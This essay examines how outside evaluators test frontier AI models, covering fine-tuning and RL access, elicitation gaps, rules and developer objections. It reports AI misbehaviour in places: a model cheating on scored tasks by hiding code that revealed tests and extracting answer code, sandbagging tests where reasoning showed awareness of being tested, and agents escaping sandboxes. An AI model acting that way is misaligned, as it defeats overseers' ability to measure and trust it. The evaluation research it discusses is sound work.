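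METR tried for a while to build a dataset of this kind, found it hard and moved on. Barnes also observed that models usually learn to do about as well as people when given a reasonably large dataset. The test may therefore rarely be reassuring, and success on it would be weak evidence that a model can run a project, since recognising a good decision is easier. Evaluators can run the test only if they have fine-tuning access.

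RL comes closest to what a developer's own researchers would do to improve a model at research. Having the weights makes an evaluator more independent of the developer, which may change or withdraw a model it hosts. With the weights, the evaluator can repeat an experiment a year later on exactly the same model. Reference-grafting, the method that recovered hidden abilities by editing activations, also requires access to the model's internals.

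### What evaluators have received

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of recent practice. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals and filters), the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR accessed the models through an interface and doesn't list fine-tuning among the things OpenAI provided.

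METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests used to score it. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

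| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it applies only to the model as OpenAI supplied it. METR had no way to find out how much a month of practice on research tasks would have changed the model.

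Training access wouldn't have solved the cheating problem, and RL might have made it worse by rewarding successful cheating. METR would have had to fix its tasks first. For Sol, better tasks were probably more urgent than permission to train.

Access to models' reasoning has been more common. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, have used it in evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag when it understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning made that result less reassuring than the scores alone would have been. In 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, the reasoning showed at least moderate signs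 that the model recognised its alignment was being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute has received versions of OpenAI's models with reduced safeguards for hacking tests. When it raised the budget on one set of these tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher budget. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also tracks models on simplified AI R&D tasks. The Institute's researchers showed in the auditing game with Llama that they can train models. With closed models, though, they can run out of time before they reach the limits of their skill. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

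Evaluators are occasionally allowed to fine-tune models. Barnes said in 2024 that developers had supported METR's research with fine-tuning access, free credits and help from internal researchers. Such support is different from an agreement to include fine-tuning in the testing of each new model before release. The developer of a current frontier model has already done the basic fine-tuning that METR's guidelines call for, so the remaining step is to train the model on research tasks similar to those in the test.

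OpenAI's playbook covers elicitation at length but doesn't mention fine-tuning. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, choose the strongest credible setup, and describe any score still rising with more effort as a lower bound. It also calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". By that standard, an evaluator who hasn't tried task-specific training should describe a research score as performance under a particular scaffold and budget, not as the most the model can do.

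### Reading about tests instead of running them

Some outside evaluation involves little or no testing. For GPT-5, METR (2025) reviewed the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case on the risks from automated R&D, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*. Anthropic's case relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal suites of AI research tests.

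METR found that the evidence in Anthropic's original report didn't establish its conclusion, and said that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had by then been public for some time with no reports of it automating any key field of research. METR's own tests of the model also supported this conclusion. Evidence from public use is a sensible way to judge a model that has been out for months, but it isn't available before release.

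A reviewer allowed two dozen questions could use one to ask whether anyone at the developer has trained the model, or an earlier snapshot, on tasks like those in the test, and how much its score rose. Answering takes almost no effort if the developer has done the experiment, and if it hasn't, the reviewer learns that the size of the elicitation gap is a guess.

Outsiders who learn something alarming may not be free to publish it. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood that the staff were checking for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked risk conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. This restriction would matter more if evaluators could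 train models, because their most important finding would be the score of a trained version that no other outsider could test.

An evaluator could avoid such agreements by paying for fine-tuning like any other customer. This no longer works well for OpenAI's models, because new customers can't join its fine-tuning platform and existing customers can use RL only on o4-mini, which is well behind Sol or Astra.

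### What the rules require

Barnes said in 2024 that METR could provide very little oversight because nobody was obliged to give it access. Rules introduced since then cover testing much more than training.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and gives fine-tuning as an example. Developers can therefore include training in their own tests, but the Code doesn't explicitly require them to let outsiders do the training. It requires them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative.

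Charnock and colleagues suggest reading "best practice" as black-box access with very little information, "state of the art" as grey-box access with substantial information, and "more innovative" as white-box access, which includes fine-tuning. They would reserve white-box access for cases such as a step change in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the results. They expect these standards to change. If their interpretation is roughly right, a company could meet the Code's requirement for most releases without letting anyone outside the company train anything.

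A voluntary standard called AEF-1 might support a demand for training access, because it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator can test how well the released version does research through an interface, but needs some way to train the model to find out how well it could do research after further training by its developer. The wording could apply to either question, so the access required depends largely on which one the evaluator and developer agree to evaluate. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, also issued guidance for third-party evaluators. This guidance can improve evaluators' methods, but it can't force developers to give them access.

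Regulators may get more access than private evaluators. The AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate models through interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under a draft of the detailed rules, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) analysed in April, these means would include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. Some employees can fine-tune the model, so the draft appears to let the Commission's evaluators do so too. The Institute supports the provision and thinks it could spare the Commission long court cases about what it may demand.

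That would be the strongest training right in any of these rules, but it belongs to the Commission. METR or Apollo could use it only if the Commission appointed them, and they would still need staff and many GPUs to run RL on research tasks.

In the United States, the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 is another route to outside scrutiny, but an audit doesn't in itself entitle the auditor to retrain a model. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators.

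Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this. An embedded evaluator could persuade staff to run a training experiment, watch one, or read the internal results. Any of these would be more informative than a week of access through an interface. But embedded evaluators still wouldn't have the authority to decide how the company's GPUs are used. METR used this kind of access when it worked on Anthropic's data for eleven weeks, and it measured the pace of research without retraining a model.

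METR doesn't seem to consider training rights its first priority either. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks developers to help it produce evidence on their internal incidents and whether training may be hiding worse problems, on whether their agents could do serious harm without being caught, and on how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities. An organisation with limited staff may reasonably think it would learn more from this evidence than from months of RL.

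### Developers' objections

Evaluators don't need a copy of a model's weights to fine-tune it or train it with RL. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and accept training data or scores through an interface, as commercial fine-tuning services do. This addresses a developer's most obvious worry about sharing the weights, which is that a hacker could steal the evaluator's copy and the developer couldn't take it back.

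Trade secrets are harder to protect. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can sometimes work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities. Evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. When a model is trained on AI research tasks, the result may itself be a trade secret. If an outsider found that a thousand practice tasks of a certain kind made a model much better at speeding up pretraining, it would be useful to rivals to know which kind.

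Training could also produce a more dangerous model. In biology, a model that has practised designing pathogens should never exist outside a secure facility. The concern is somewhat weaker for AI research, because developers are already trying to make their models better at it. It is more serious if the trained model is also less likely to follow rules, or if the evaluator runs it somewhere with weak security.

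Recent incidents lend some support to this concern. OpenAI disclosed that its models, in configurations with reduced safeguards, had reached the public internet during outside evaluators' hacking tests. One case involved tests by the UK AI Security Institute that had internet access. RL would involve many more runs than these tests did. But OpenAI's own agents have also escaped their sandboxes, so keeping the work inside the company doesn't guarantee containment.

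Finally, outside access takes up the time of staff who may already be busy preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues propose a single liaison at the company and standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate everything from the beginning each time. Training on long research tasks also requires thousands of GPU-hours, which the developer would have to divert from its own research unless the evaluator could pay for them.

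Charnock and colleagues think ordinary precautions from other industries can deal with most of the security risks. A developer can screen the evaluators, give them temporary accounts that expire automatically, log what they do, and have them work in a room on its premises. For the next year or two, a locked room and a contract are probably more realistic than more technical solutions. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that keep data hidden even while programs use it, still require everyone involved to be online at once. Cryptographic proofs that a company ran the computation it claims are still inefficient for very large models.

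In the gpt-oss experiments, OpenAI fine-tuned for biology and cybersecurity but not for self-improvement, the category that covers AI R&D. According to its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the company left out self-improvement because it considered the model far from the High threshold in that category and thought incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to raise the relevant abilities by much.

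The first part of that argument is a reasonable way to save effort if the model really was far below the threshold. Being below the threshold can't have been enough on its own, because the OpenAI model card says the default model was also below the indicative thresholds in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI fine-tuned it for both. The second part is a prediction of what an evaluator would want to measure. Du and colleagues have since achieved a large gain with a smaller open model, although mostly through imitation, and winning Kaggle medals is far short of matching a mid-career research engineer. OpenAI may have been right about gpt-oss, but it would need a new argument for a model as capable as Astra.

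### Training on the developer's machines

A more practical proposal is for the evaluator to design the training and the developer to carry it out. The gpt-oss review came fairly close to this. OpenAI showed METR and other reviewers a draft of its paper, a detailed description of its training data, and transcripts from o4-mini after the same kind of fine-tuning. The reviewers then met the researchers and made recommendations.

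One of METR's most urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten experts on the other three biology tests, so a high score on ProtocolQA could have changed the overall verdict. METR did not train the model itself, but it asked OpenAI to fine-tune on data that resembled the test more closely, and OpenAI responded by adding laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors.

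OpenAI reported that it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR counted 8 and considered one more, a request for clear criteria for when a model counts as High, only partially addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them, so an outside evaluator can improve the training without being able to interpret the resulting score.

In a fuller version for AI research, the evaluator might build a set of research tasks, give the developer some of them for training, along with their scoring scripts, and keep the rest for testing. The developer would train a copy of the model on its own machines, with its own methods. The evaluator would test the copy and the original through an interface and report both scores. The developer would then destroy or secure the copy.

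The developer has an incentive to train the model badly, since a large gain might mean costly safeguards or a delayed release. It could also train the model badly by accident, for example by choosing a poor reward. The evaluator should therefore also ask for scores on the training tasks. If the model went from 30 to 60 on those tasks and from 30 to 32 on the test, it learned something that didn't carry over. If it stayed at 30 on both, either the training failed or the model couldn't or wouldn't improve.

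Before the developer trains its frontier model, the evaluator can check the tasks by training an open model on them. If the open model improves from 20 to 35 and the frontier model doesn't improve at all, the tasks and scoring work, and the developer needs to explain the difference. METR's guidelines also suggest applying the whole procedure to a password-locked model, in which an ability has been deliberately hidden. If the developer's training can't recover that ability, a lack of improvement in the real model means little.

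Keeping the test tasks secret is difficult, because an evaluator who uses the developer's interface has to send them to the developer's servers. The evaluator would need either a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them, and trust that the developer complies, or a secure environment for the test that the developer can't read. It would also help to agree before the training that the evaluator may publish both scores, whatever they are.

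The length of the evaluation period also limits what evaluators can train. Charnock and colleagues describe periods that range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Twenty business days is about four weeks, or 672 hours. That is enough time for RL on short Kaggle-style tasks or fine-tuning on transcripts, but not for RL on 8-hour tasks, which takes 800 hours or more before any testing. For long research tasks, the developer would have to start with an earlier snapshot or accept results that arrive after release.

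### Open-weight models as a substitute

External evaluators don't need permission to train a model whose weights are public. METR has tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without their makers' involvement, and these make up 3 of the 15 model evaluations it has listed since March 2023. It did the other 12 in partnership with developers, who provided access and tokens but no payment.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, an evaluator could wait for an open model that matches a given closed model, train it on research tasks, and use its gain to estimate how much the same training would have improved the closed one. Suppose a closed model scores 60 in August, an open model reaches 60 in December, and a month of training raises the open model to 72. The evaluator could then say in January that the August model might have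 reached roughly 72.

That is too late to affect the August release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, so a new model can easily come out within a four-month gap. The estimate would be more useful for choosing a safety margin. If training added about 12 points to each of several open models in turn, a developer would have some reason to leave at least that much room between a closed model's score and its threshold.

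However, two models with the same score may not improve equally with further training. One might score 60 because its developer had already trained it on many similar tasks, so more training would add little, while another might score 60 with hardly any such training and improve a lot. Outsiders usually can't tell which is true of a closed model. The four-month figure is also an overall estimate, and the gap could be wider on long research projects than on the benchmarks that developers compete over. Using an open model as a substitute doesn't help against sandbagging, because the open model trying its best isn't evidence that the closed one does.

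An evaluator's training would also probably be less effective than a frontier developer's. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with what it calls a field-leading set of methods, and a developer with such methods might gain 25 points where an outsider gained 12.

Even so, outsiders haven't fully used the access they already have. The large gains in published work came from a model with 35 billion parameters, while Tinker's customers can train one with a trillion. Repeating Du and colleagues' experiment at that size would require money and skilled staff, but no agreement with a developer. Outsiders could also test OpenAI's prediction about gpt-oss-120b by training it on machine learning research and seeing whether its abilities improve as little as the company expected.
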